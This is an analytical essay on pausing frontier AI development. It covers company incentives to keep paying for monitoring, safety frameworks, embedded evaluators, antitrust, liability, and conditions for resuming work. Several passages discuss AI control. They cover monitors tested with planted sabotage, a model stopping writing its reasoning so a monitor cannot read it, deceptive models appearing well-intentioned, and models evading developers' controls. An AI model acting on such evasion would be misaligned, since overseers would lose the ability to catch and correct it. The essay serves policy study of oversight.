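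The biologists had to agree on rules, and for the most dangerous experiments they could borrow procedures that laboratories already used for deadly germs. Developers and outside experts could probably do something similar for AI in a few months by writing shared protocols based on existing tests and monitoring. But inventing a reliable way to supervise models more capable than people is a research problem that can't be solved at a meeting. Detection research during the nuclear moratorium is a closer parallel for that work, and it needed years of steady funding.

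A deadline would be easy to copy, but companies must lose something if they miss it. OpenAI's proposed limits would provide that incentive, but also a reason to declare weak safeguards good enough. The biologists at Asilomar had the same conflict of interest, but NIH turned their statement into detailed guidelines and could withhold funding from anyone who ignored them. If AI companies wrote the safeguards that would let them restart, someone outside the companies would need similar power to reject those safeguards.

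## Whether developers would keep paying for oversight after the pause

AI companies have no funder like NIH to hold them to what they agreed, so they would go back to competing with their newest models after a pause. They could pay the fixed cost of inventing an oversight method during the pause, but the cost of running it would continue and would hurt them most once they were competing again.

### Two companies and a method that takes 10 percent of compute

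Suppose two equal AI companies each earn a profit of $10 billion a year, before the costs of oversight and accidents. For $3 billion, researchers could develop a monitoring method that uses 10 percent of a company's compute. After that:

- A company that uses the method loses $1 billion a year, because it could have sold that compute to customers.
- If only one company uses it, the other can offer a faster and cheaper product, and $2 billion of profit a year moves to that rival.
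- Each company that goes without the method might cause a serious accident, which would bring lawsuits and new restrictions on the whole industry. This risk costs each of the two companies an average of $1.5 billion a year.

During a pause, the first two costs shrink because both companies have spare chips that they had been using for capability research. Suppose the first cost falls to $0.2 billion and the second to $0.3 billion, and governments pay the $3 billion to develop the method. The table shows each company's yearly profit in billions of dollars.

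| Period | Both use the method | Only one uses it (user / rival) | Neither uses it | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause, including the cost of invention | 7.5 | 2.5 / 10.5 | 7 | Neither develops it |
| During the pause | 9.8 | 8 / 8.8 | 7 | Both use it |
| After the pause, with no common standard | 9 | 5.5 / 10.5 | 7 | Both drop it |
| After the pause, with a binding standard | 9 | 5.5 / 8.5 | 5 | Both use it |

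During the pause, a company that dropped the method would gain $0.5 billion but lose $1.5 billion through the added risk of an accident. After the pause, it would gain $3 billion and still lose only $1.5 billion. Both companies would therefore keep the method during the pause and drop it afterwards, so their behaviour during the pause would be a poor guide to what they did next. After dropping it they would earn $7 billion each, compared with $9 billion each if both kept it.

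The last row adds a $4 billion fine and an auditor with an even chance of catching a company that drops the method. The expected fine of $2 billion is more than the $1.5 billion net gain from dropping it, so both companies keep it.

These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out that companies compete year after year. A company that dropped the method might gain $1.5 billion in the first year, but once its rival noticed and did the same, both would earn $2 billion a year less than before. The prospect of that loss could deter both without any law. But customers and rivals cannot see whether a company is running a monitor, so a company that dropped its monitor might keep its advantage for years. The deterrent also disappears if a company believes the next year or two will decide who wins the race.

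### When companies need proof and when they need penalties

The third row of the table is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. A small change in the assumptions produces a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. Suppose a single accident would lead governments to shut down both companies' best models, so that the risk costs each company $4 billion a year unless both use monitoring. If only one company dropped monitoring, it would now earn $8 billion instead of $9 billion. But if only one company used it, that company would earn $3 billion, compared with $6 billion if neither did.

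In a stag hunt, each company prefers to keep using an oversight method as long as its rival does, so it mainly needs proof that the rival is doing so, which an outside evaluator could supply. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by dropping the method even when it knows that its rival is still using it, so it will keep the method only if it faces a penalty for dropping it or the method becomes cheaper.

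Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the whole race as a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith thinks that label can make the problem look harder than it is. In his example of two countries, the extinction risk is 50 percent if a country wins the race, 60 percent if its rival wins and 10 percent if neither rushes. This can be a prisoner's dilemma or a less gloomy game, depending on how much each government wants to win.

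Suppose a government values extinction at 0 and winning at 1. If its rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5, while holding back as well gives a 90 percent chance of a shared future. The government should hold back too if it values that future at more than 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, which makes the race a stag hunt. If it values the shared future at less than that, it rushes whatever its rival does. Carlsmith places the value of the shared future somewhere between the values of the two victories. If it lies halfway, the race is a stag hunt as long as each government values its rival's victory at more than about 0.11. The race becomes a prisoner's dilemma only for governments that consider losing almost as bad as extinction.

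Carlsmith describes a more hopeful case, in which holding back is the only stable choice. This can happen if a second country joining the race would add a separate chance of catastrophe without improving its own prospects enough to make up for it. He also warns that in a stag hunt, pessimism can be self-fulfilling.

A company deciding whether to keep a monitor has less reason for restraint than the countries in Carlsmith's example. A country that rushes alone in his example raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, while a company that drops one monitor might raise it by a tiny fraction of a point and would save money immediately. Oversight after a pause is therefore more likely than the race to be a prisoner's dilemma. But a government can penalise companies in its own country, which is why Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about agreements between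 countries.

### How companies treat costly oversight now

Companies have already written rules for themselves about when to accept the costs of oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

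By their standard, a framework should commit the company to pausing development or deployment if its safeguards fall short. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for these steps, and it is often unclear who would make the final decision. Several also measure risk relative to their competitors. If a rival dropped a monitor, such a company could argue under its own policy that dropping its monitor too would add little risk.

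Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without clearly explaining why. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The study assessed what companies had written by late 2025, and a company might do more or less than its framework requires. But employees and regulators can cite little in a vague framework when managers want to save money.

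Developers can fail to keep even safety commitments that require little compute when a product is ready. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating international safety pledges, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. The company had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March without publishing details of its safety tests, although publishing test results takes far less than a tenth of a company's compute. Google DeepMind said it had shared the model with several outside experts and with Britain's AI Security Institute, but the institute received it only after the release. The pledges were voluntary, so the parliamentarians could do little more than ask Google to clarify its commitment.

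Anthropic discloses more, and its disclosures show that oversight can lapse even at a company that wants it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, notes that the company had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for misuse. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

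METR staff checked the second of these judgements in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

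If METR is right, mid-2026 models were safe in large part because they were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. As models improved, companies would lose that protection and have to pay for oversight to replace it. Their present spending therefore doesn't show whether they would keep paying for oversight under the conditions that would follow a pause.

### Evaluators inside the companies

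Testing a finished model cannot reveal whether a company still monitors it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more generally that many dangers depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, including whether its monitors cover everywhere the model runs. An embedded evaluator could notice if a company quietly switched a monitor off.

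Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team such access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six evaluators had moved in and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. This is a real change from the misalignment review, which Anthropic had the right to block but did not.

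Anthropic can still remove confidential details. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That aim is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement.

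METR used its freedom to disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

In November, OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms for those two groups.

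| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo needs formal confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees tell it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on any further access | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

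The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model privately, long before release. Transluce will at least give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also report which of its requests for access OpenAI refused.

Altman had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that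 it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's programme because nobody forced the company to start it, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since the main readers of its work will be OpenAI's own researchers.

These arrangements could help most if adoption is a stag hunt, in which each company prefers to keep its oversight as long as its rivals do, because each could learn that the others were keeping theirs. They would help less in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by cutting oversight whatever its rivals do. An evaluator might see a company drop an expensive monitor but only be able to report it, perhaps with the details redacted. OpenAI's pilots also last only weeks or months, so a company that planned to cut its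 oversight could let them expire first.

### The race to the top

Amodei is more optimistic about how competition affects safety. He accepts that commercial pressure can drive a race to the bottom, but thinks a company can counter it with what he calls a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts a responsible practice and does well, so others want to match it.

Amodei's best evidence comes from hiring. In his second essay, he writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic recruited came because of some responsible practice. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in it once a few candidates have told them. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

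Some of the record supports him. Altman promised embedded evaluators on the same day that Amodei called for them, and two months later OpenAI had four groups under contract. OpenAI also published a safety framework within a few months of Anthropic's in 2023. But pressure from governments could explain part of what looks like imitation. OpenAI presented its evaluators as a way to meet the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors, and many of the later frameworks followed a government summit in Seoul in 2024.

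The framework scores are stronger evidence against the theory. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the industry's best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent. If companies were racing to match each other's best practices, several should have been approaching that score. The median was a third of it, and even Anthropic was 20 points below. The gap was widest for governance, such as audits and clear responsibility for decisions, where the best available practices would have earned 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Those practices need little new science, so a lack of technical knowledge does not explain why so few companies had copied them.

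Companies seem to match rivals' practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can easily learn that a company has embedded evaluators, but would find it harder to learn that the evaluators can't access its internal messages, and harder still to learn that a monitor covers only half of its agents. The race to the top therefore does least to keep companies paying running costs, which mostly fund routine work that outsiders don't notice. Mowshowitz also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

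Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei warned about while it prepared to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation works by changing what is profitable.

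The employees whose choices are supposed to drive the race to the top seem to doubt that it is enough. More than 1,200 of them signed the July statement, which cited "intense competitive pressure" and asked the US government for help. They would have had less reason to ask if hiring alone could make companies keep paying for safety.

### Whether competitors may agree on a standard

The companies could try to write a common standard themselves. In the example, a contract requiring both to use the monitoring method would raise each company's profit from $7 billion to $9 billion. But US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise to use a tenth of their compute on something customers don't want could look like an agreement to sell less or charge more.

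A safety motive is a weak defence under US antitrust law for an agreement to limit competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies that agreed to stop competing on safety spending would be making a similar argument. They would have a better case for a standard that only described how to test a monitor, because they could still compete on price and quality.

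On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. A public statement of support is much weaker evidence of a conspiracy than a signed contract, but even an unsuccessful suit can make company lawyers nervous about meetings with rivals.

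In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the question. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may do. Guidance could make it safer to share test methods and accident reports. It would help less with a binding promise to keep paying for oversight, because guidance does not normally stop customers from suing.

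Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies already learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately is so hard, socially and legally. These publications seldom contain enough detail for another company to copy a method, so Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Redactions like Anthropic's work against that, since the details that would help a rival build safer models may also help it build them faster.

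A law requiring every company to use the method would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies would not have to make agreements with their competitors. It would also bind any company that had refused to join such an agreement.

### What could keep the methods in use

Legal penalties will keep developers paying for oversight only if they are large compared with the savings from dropping it. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own safety framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. In the example, dropping the method brings a net gain of $1.5 billion a year, so the state would have to prove 1,500 violations a year, at the maximum fine, to cancel the gain. Because companies write their own frameworks, such a law also gives them a reason to keep their promises vague. The European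 Union's code of practice leaves less room for this because it specifies what a framework has to contain.

A regulator would also have to know whether the oversight worked. Cotra thinks lasting safety will probably need shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, but that nobody yet understands the risks well enough to write them. If a law only required companies to use 10 percent of their compute for monitoring, a company could comply with a monitor that caught nothing. Researchers could use a pause to develop reliable tests of monitors, which would make a later law much harder to evade.

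Liability gives companies a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. It would also work better after a pause that produced a proven, published oversight method, because a company that caused an accident without using that method would find it hard to claim it had taken reasonable care. But neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz thinks liability alone could ensure safety.

Liability works badly for the largest disasters because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $200 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The average harm is $10 billion a year, but the company's average loss is only $0.2 billion, so it would not spend $1 billion a year to prevent the disaster.

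Compulsory insurance could give developers more reason to keep paying for oversight, since an insurer would cover some of the damage and might charge less to companies that let it inspect their monitors. But insurers set their prices largely from past losses, and there are none from an AI catastrophe. They would also limit how much they paid, so the worst outcomes would remain uninsured.

Governments could use their spending as leverage, as NIH did with genetics grants, by buying AI services only from companies that used approved oversight. In the example, a company would keep using the method if these contracts added more than $1.5 billion to its yearly profit. A government could start this sooner than a new system of fines, but it wouldn't influence a company that didn't want the contracts.

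Making the method cheaper requires the least enforcement. In the example, the method uses 10 percent of compute, and dropping it is worth $3 billion a year to a company, or about $0.3 billion for each percentage point. The company's own share of the added accident risk is $1.5 billion. If researchers cut the overhead to less than 5 percent, each company would do better to keep the method even if its rival dropped it. Nobody knows the break-even point for a real company, and stronger models might need more monitoring, which would push the cost back up. Still, a pause agreement could set researchers a target for running cost, and that work would be easier to fund while every company had spare chips than after they had all resumed racing.

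## Making resumption depend on demonstrated oversight

Companies can wait out a pause that ends on a fixed date. If the pause ended only when better oversight had passed a test, companies that wanted to restart would have a reason to pay for the research. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $500 million a month. A better monitor would not bring that income sooner if the pause were fixed at two years, but if the pause ended when a monitor passed, research that brought the pass forward by three months would be worth up to $1.5 billion to the developer.

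For the same $1.5 billion, the company could lobby for an easier test. Its incentive to do the research also depends on who may restart. If one company's success allowed every company to restart, each might wait for a rival to do the work. But if each company had to pass separately, one that succeeded would want to keep its method secret. An agreement could give the first company to pass a head start of a few months, provided it published its method.

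*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes between progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development. A resumption condition depends on risk evaluation to determine when restraint should end, so it can be no more reliable than the evaluators' ability to tell oversight that works from oversight that only appears to work.

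### What a condition has to specify

The trigger determines which work has to stop. It can be a measured capability, such as skill at designing biological weapons, or an amount of training compute. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer compute, because regulators can count it before a dangerous model exists, while tests for dangerous capabilities miss dangers that nobody has thought of. They suggest that an expert panel revise the limit when better algorithms let a model reach a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. They also want a substantial safety margin, because the tests behind these revisions are imprecise.

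The test for restarting work can measure something different from what triggered the pause. For example, a company could be required to stop when it reaches a compute limit and allowed to resume once it demonstrates good monitoring.

Someone has to run the test, and Karpf objects to letting the AI industry police itself. Many campaign groups agree. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others in writing to Senate leaders to ask for binding government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

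A company also needs a way to appeal against a mistaken or political refusal. Anthropic did not know what concern it had to address when the US government restricted two of its models in June 2026. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei says he now wants the government to be able to block training, internal use and release, but through a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

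Finally, a company that goes ahead without passing has to lose more than it gains. The maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, or about an hour and a half of income from the model in the example. A regulator could instead forbid the company to use or sell the model, which would remove most of the gain.

### From company promises to treaties

Companies wrote the first conditions of this kind for themselves. Under a responsible scaling policy, a company names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that a model with them would require. It then promises not to proceed until those safeguards are ready.

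Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, supported these policies in *We're Not Ready*. He favoured a worldwide pause, but he thought far more people could agree on a conditional promise. Someone who believes dangerous AI is decades away gives up little by agreeing to stop if a test shows otherwise. Karnofsky also thought governments should eventually impose stricter rules than companies chose for themselves.

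Paul Christiano took a similar position in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought an immediate pause would be safest in an ideal world. But because the risk was still low, he considered it defensible to continue development with a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to rising danger. He wanted companies to make their policies concrete and public so that outsiders could debate whether they were adequate.

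A conditional promise can also encourage a company to start safety research before it has to pause. In one of Gan's models, a company moves compute from customers to safety research early, without changing its capabilities schedule. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75 percent to 51 percent. A company that saw a trigger approaching would have a commercial reason to do the same.

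By 2026, however, the companies' promises to pause depended mostly on their own judgement. Many of their safety frameworks commit them only to "consider" a pause. Amodei calls pausing infeasible and undesirable. He believes AI can be built safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he does not specify what evidence would change this belief or let anyone outside Anthropic make the decision.

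Some proposals make a pause conditional on what rivals do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, wants a leading company to stop capability research alone, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. Irving doubts that companies would be more willing to make a conditional promise to pause if their rivals do, because they would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about those rivals, which companies seldom do. The same doubt applies to a promise to stop when a model looks dangerous, because evidence about a model's intentions will usually be ambiguous too.

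Proposals for governments set much higher standards. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supported going ahead. These requirements go beyond oversight, because the public could reject a system that every scientist considered safe. They also leave open who would measure the scientific consensus and how much disagreement it could contain.

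*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. Its draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement. MIRI leaves the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions open, but suggests four:

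- Alignment researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years.
- Experts have an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent people from misusing or spreading dangerous AI.
- A globally monitored project carries out further development with due caution.

The limits on training make the first two conditions hard to meet. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the compute the draft would allow for a new model. Researchers would have to build their record on existing models and smaller new ones, then persuade other experts that the results applied to superintelligence. MIRI accepts that this could take decades. It opposes delaying a pause until models are more informative, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Once a model can cause a catastrophe merely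 by running, governments have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They allow restricted development until AI outperforms top experts in the mid-2030s, then pause it. The year 2040 is part of a recommended scenario, not a deadline. Lifland says the group's underlying aim is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. But if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Resuming for that reason would not depend on oversight, so a company that expected talks to collapse would have less reason to spend money on passing an oversight test.

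Under the group's proposal, a company could keep advancing only while its monthly risk stayed below a ceiling. Whether any company could do this depends on how productive safety research is. Even a ceiling of 1 percent a month would let substantial risk accumulate. A company that stayed exactly at that level would have an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year and a 45 percent chance within five. Assessors would also have to distinguish a risk of 1 percent from one of 3 percent, but METR's review of Anthropic's models produced only a best guess of "low".

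### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had proposed by December 2026. None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes Anthropic's draft and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders.

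| Proposal | Condition for going ahead | Who evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | The model meets government safety standards before internal use or release | Government evaluators inside the company |
| MONITOR Act | The government approves the model before release | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a dangerous model | Independent verification organisations |
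| Anthropic's draft | The government has not found a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay |
| Sanders's bill | None; it bans superintelligence permanently | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would police the industry |

These are mainly conditions for using or releasing a model. They would not start or end a general pause, but a pause agreement could use the same evaluators and powers.

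The SAFE AI Act comes closest to making oversight itself a condition. CAISI, a government centre, could require a company to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Much would depend on how officials defined the levels, because a loose definition could be met by an engineer who approves a 30,000-line change without reading it.

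According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would also bring civil penalties, due process for companies and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The emergency authority would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, a few months after Jurkovic thinks superintelligence might arrive if nobody slows down (early 2028).

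Anthropic's draft assigns the burden of proof differently from the SAFE and MONITOR bills. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

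Suppose evaluators examine a very capable model and cannot tell whether its monitor would catch deliberate sabotage. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could release the model, because nobody had found an imminent risk. Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, officials could withhold approval until the developer had better evidence. Only the licensing system gives the developer a reason to find out how well its monitor works. Uncertainty about oversight will be common for years, so the choice between these rules may matter more than the exact level of risk a law allows.

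Hashim (2026) judged in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would arguably make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. The draft would also override some state laws, although Amodei wrote six weeks later that states should be able to exceed federal rules. Amodei's November principles are also stronger because they would let the government block training and internal use whenever the risk to the public was unacceptable. Congress has not yet seen how Anthropic would turn those principles into legal text.

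Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that the ban in Sanders's bill is permanent. A company could not end it by improving oversight, so the ban would create no commercial demand for oversight research. It could still help researchers with other funding by giving them more time.

### What could count as demonstrated oversight

An assessor can plant sabotage in realistic work and count how much of it a monitor finds, which gives a result that companies cannot easily dispute. If the monitor catches all of 300 planted faults, and those faults are a fair sample of their kind, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1 percent of such faults. The result does not extend to kinds of sabotage that the assessor did not plant. The assessor also has to limit false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything will catch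 every fault.

**Results at different gaps.** Researchers can also use older models to supervise newer ones and measure how performance changes as the gap in ability widens. Here are two invented methods, with the gap in the Elo points that Engels and colleagues used for general ability:

| Gap between supervisor and system | Faults missed by method A | Faults missed by method B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1% | 4% |
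| 200 points | 3% | 4.5% |
| 300 points | 9% | 5% |
| 400 points, if the trend continues | 27% | 5.5% |

Method B is the better choice for a restart, even though a test at a gap of 100 points would favour method A. The last row is a projection, and a new model might break the trend by finding a different way to deceive. The trend is still much more informative than a single score, and researchers could measure it during a pause using companies' existing models.

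An outside auditor can check whether a company runs the same monitor it tested, whether the monitor covers all the agents it is supposed to, and whether the company reported its failures as well as its successes. An embedded evaluator could keep checking after development resumes. But confirming that a company follows its procedures doesn't show that those procedures would stop a capable model from escaping human control. Hashim and colleagues report that the US government has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Auditors will therefore soon be easier to find than reliable tests for them to apply.

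Under Anthropic's draft, a company could pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on their results. An evaluator hoping for another contract would still have a reason not to displease the company. A regulator could remove most of that pressure by collecting fees from all developers and choosing the evaluators itself.

A safety case combines evidence about a system into an argument that it is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. Setting out the steps of the argument lets a critic find the weakest one. For example, if the argument depends on a monitor reading the model's written reasoning, the critic can ask what happens if the model stops writing its reasoning down.

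A safety case can only use evidence that exists. In judging Anthropic's models, METR mostly relied on the argument that their abilities were too limited to be dangerous. That argument will fail as models improve, and the developer will then have to show that its safeguards work or that the model has good intentions. It can get some evidence about safeguards by planting faults and checking whether they are caught. Evidence about intentions is much harder to get, because a deceptive model would try to look well-intentioned.

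### Westover's case against safety cases

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, attacks the plan of letting companies continue until auditors reject their safety cases. Westover begins by imagining a magic box that knows whether deploying a model would directly cause harm. Even with such a box, he thinks, it would be a mistake to rely only on its verdicts:

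- Spies could steal the algorithms behind a dangerous model even if its developer never used it.
- A promise to stop later is hard to believe, while a company that slows down now shows other companies and governments that it is serious.
- If the box called for a stop without much warning, countries might have too little time to negotiate an agreement.
- Companies that feared a bad verdict would deploy fewer models and run fewer risky tests, so the public would know less about what AI could do.

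He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected.

Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on complicated personal judgements while companies and investors pressed them to let progress continue. He expects companies to carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Loose standards would also let regulators favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety. He thinks auditors might also hold a company back for so long that an adversary built powerful AI first.

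Westover would slow AI research with rules that don't require anyone to judge whether AI is safe. Companies might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or stop using any model made after January 2026 for that work. The rules could also limit compute for AI research to 10 percent of its level at the end of 2026, or to nothing. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security and alignment, and researchers would develop a proper science of risk assessment.

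He makes a convincing case for slowing down now. The attack on Hugging Face and several other security failures have already shown that developing AI at full speed is unsafe, so governments do not need to wait for an auditor to find a particular model dangerous. A cap on compute is also much easier to write into law than a standard for safety cases.

But a cap gives companies no reward for better oversight. Under Dean and Larsen's 15 percent limit, a company that halved the number of attacks its monitor missed would still get 15 percent. Westover hopes for an international ban that lasts until there is a science of building powerful AI safely, so his plan will also eventually need a test for whether that science exists, and somebody to make the decision.

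Other defenders of tests do not claim that the tests would work well. Lifland, who recommends Westover's article, thinks contested judgements about whether to block a model are unavoidable given the current science. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

Westover's worry about pressure also applies less strongly once development has stopped. An unclear verdict usually lets a company carry on when the industry is running, because an official has to take responsibility for stopping it, but during a pause the company would have to keep waiting. The slowdown could therefore start with a simple cap, which could be relaxed when companies pass a test of oversight. This arrangement would increase the chance that the pause never ends.

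### A test that nobody can pass

Matthew Barnett made the best-known version of this objection in 2023. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no predictable end. He saw no way to prove that a new system was safe, since an AI might hide its intentions even from close examination. He doubted that companies could provide such proof within decades if the law demanded it. Overhang would make the decision to resume harder each year, because people would fear a larger jump in capabilities after a longer wait.

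Barnett pointed to nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its reactors for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Building nuclear plants remained legal in the United States, but regulators could keep adding requirements, and capacity hardly grew. He also thought that as training became cheaper, enforcing a ban on AI would eventually require something like a global police state.

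Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, sees little risk that AI development would stop for an extremely long time. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget it, and future societies can decide to restart. Grace thinks too little regulation would do vastly more harm than too much. By contrast, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause would frighten investors and bring on an AI winter, a long period of low funding, because investment drives short-term progress and depends on momentum. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

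The investment argument supports a slow restart better than a permanent stop. By wolajacy's own account, chips would keep improving after investors left, so advanced AI would gradually become cheaper to build. A slower restart would also give people more time to check each new model. Barnett's argument is stronger because it depends on the wording of the rule. If the law required a proof that nobody could give, a government could keep refusing permission no matter how much money investors were ready to spend.

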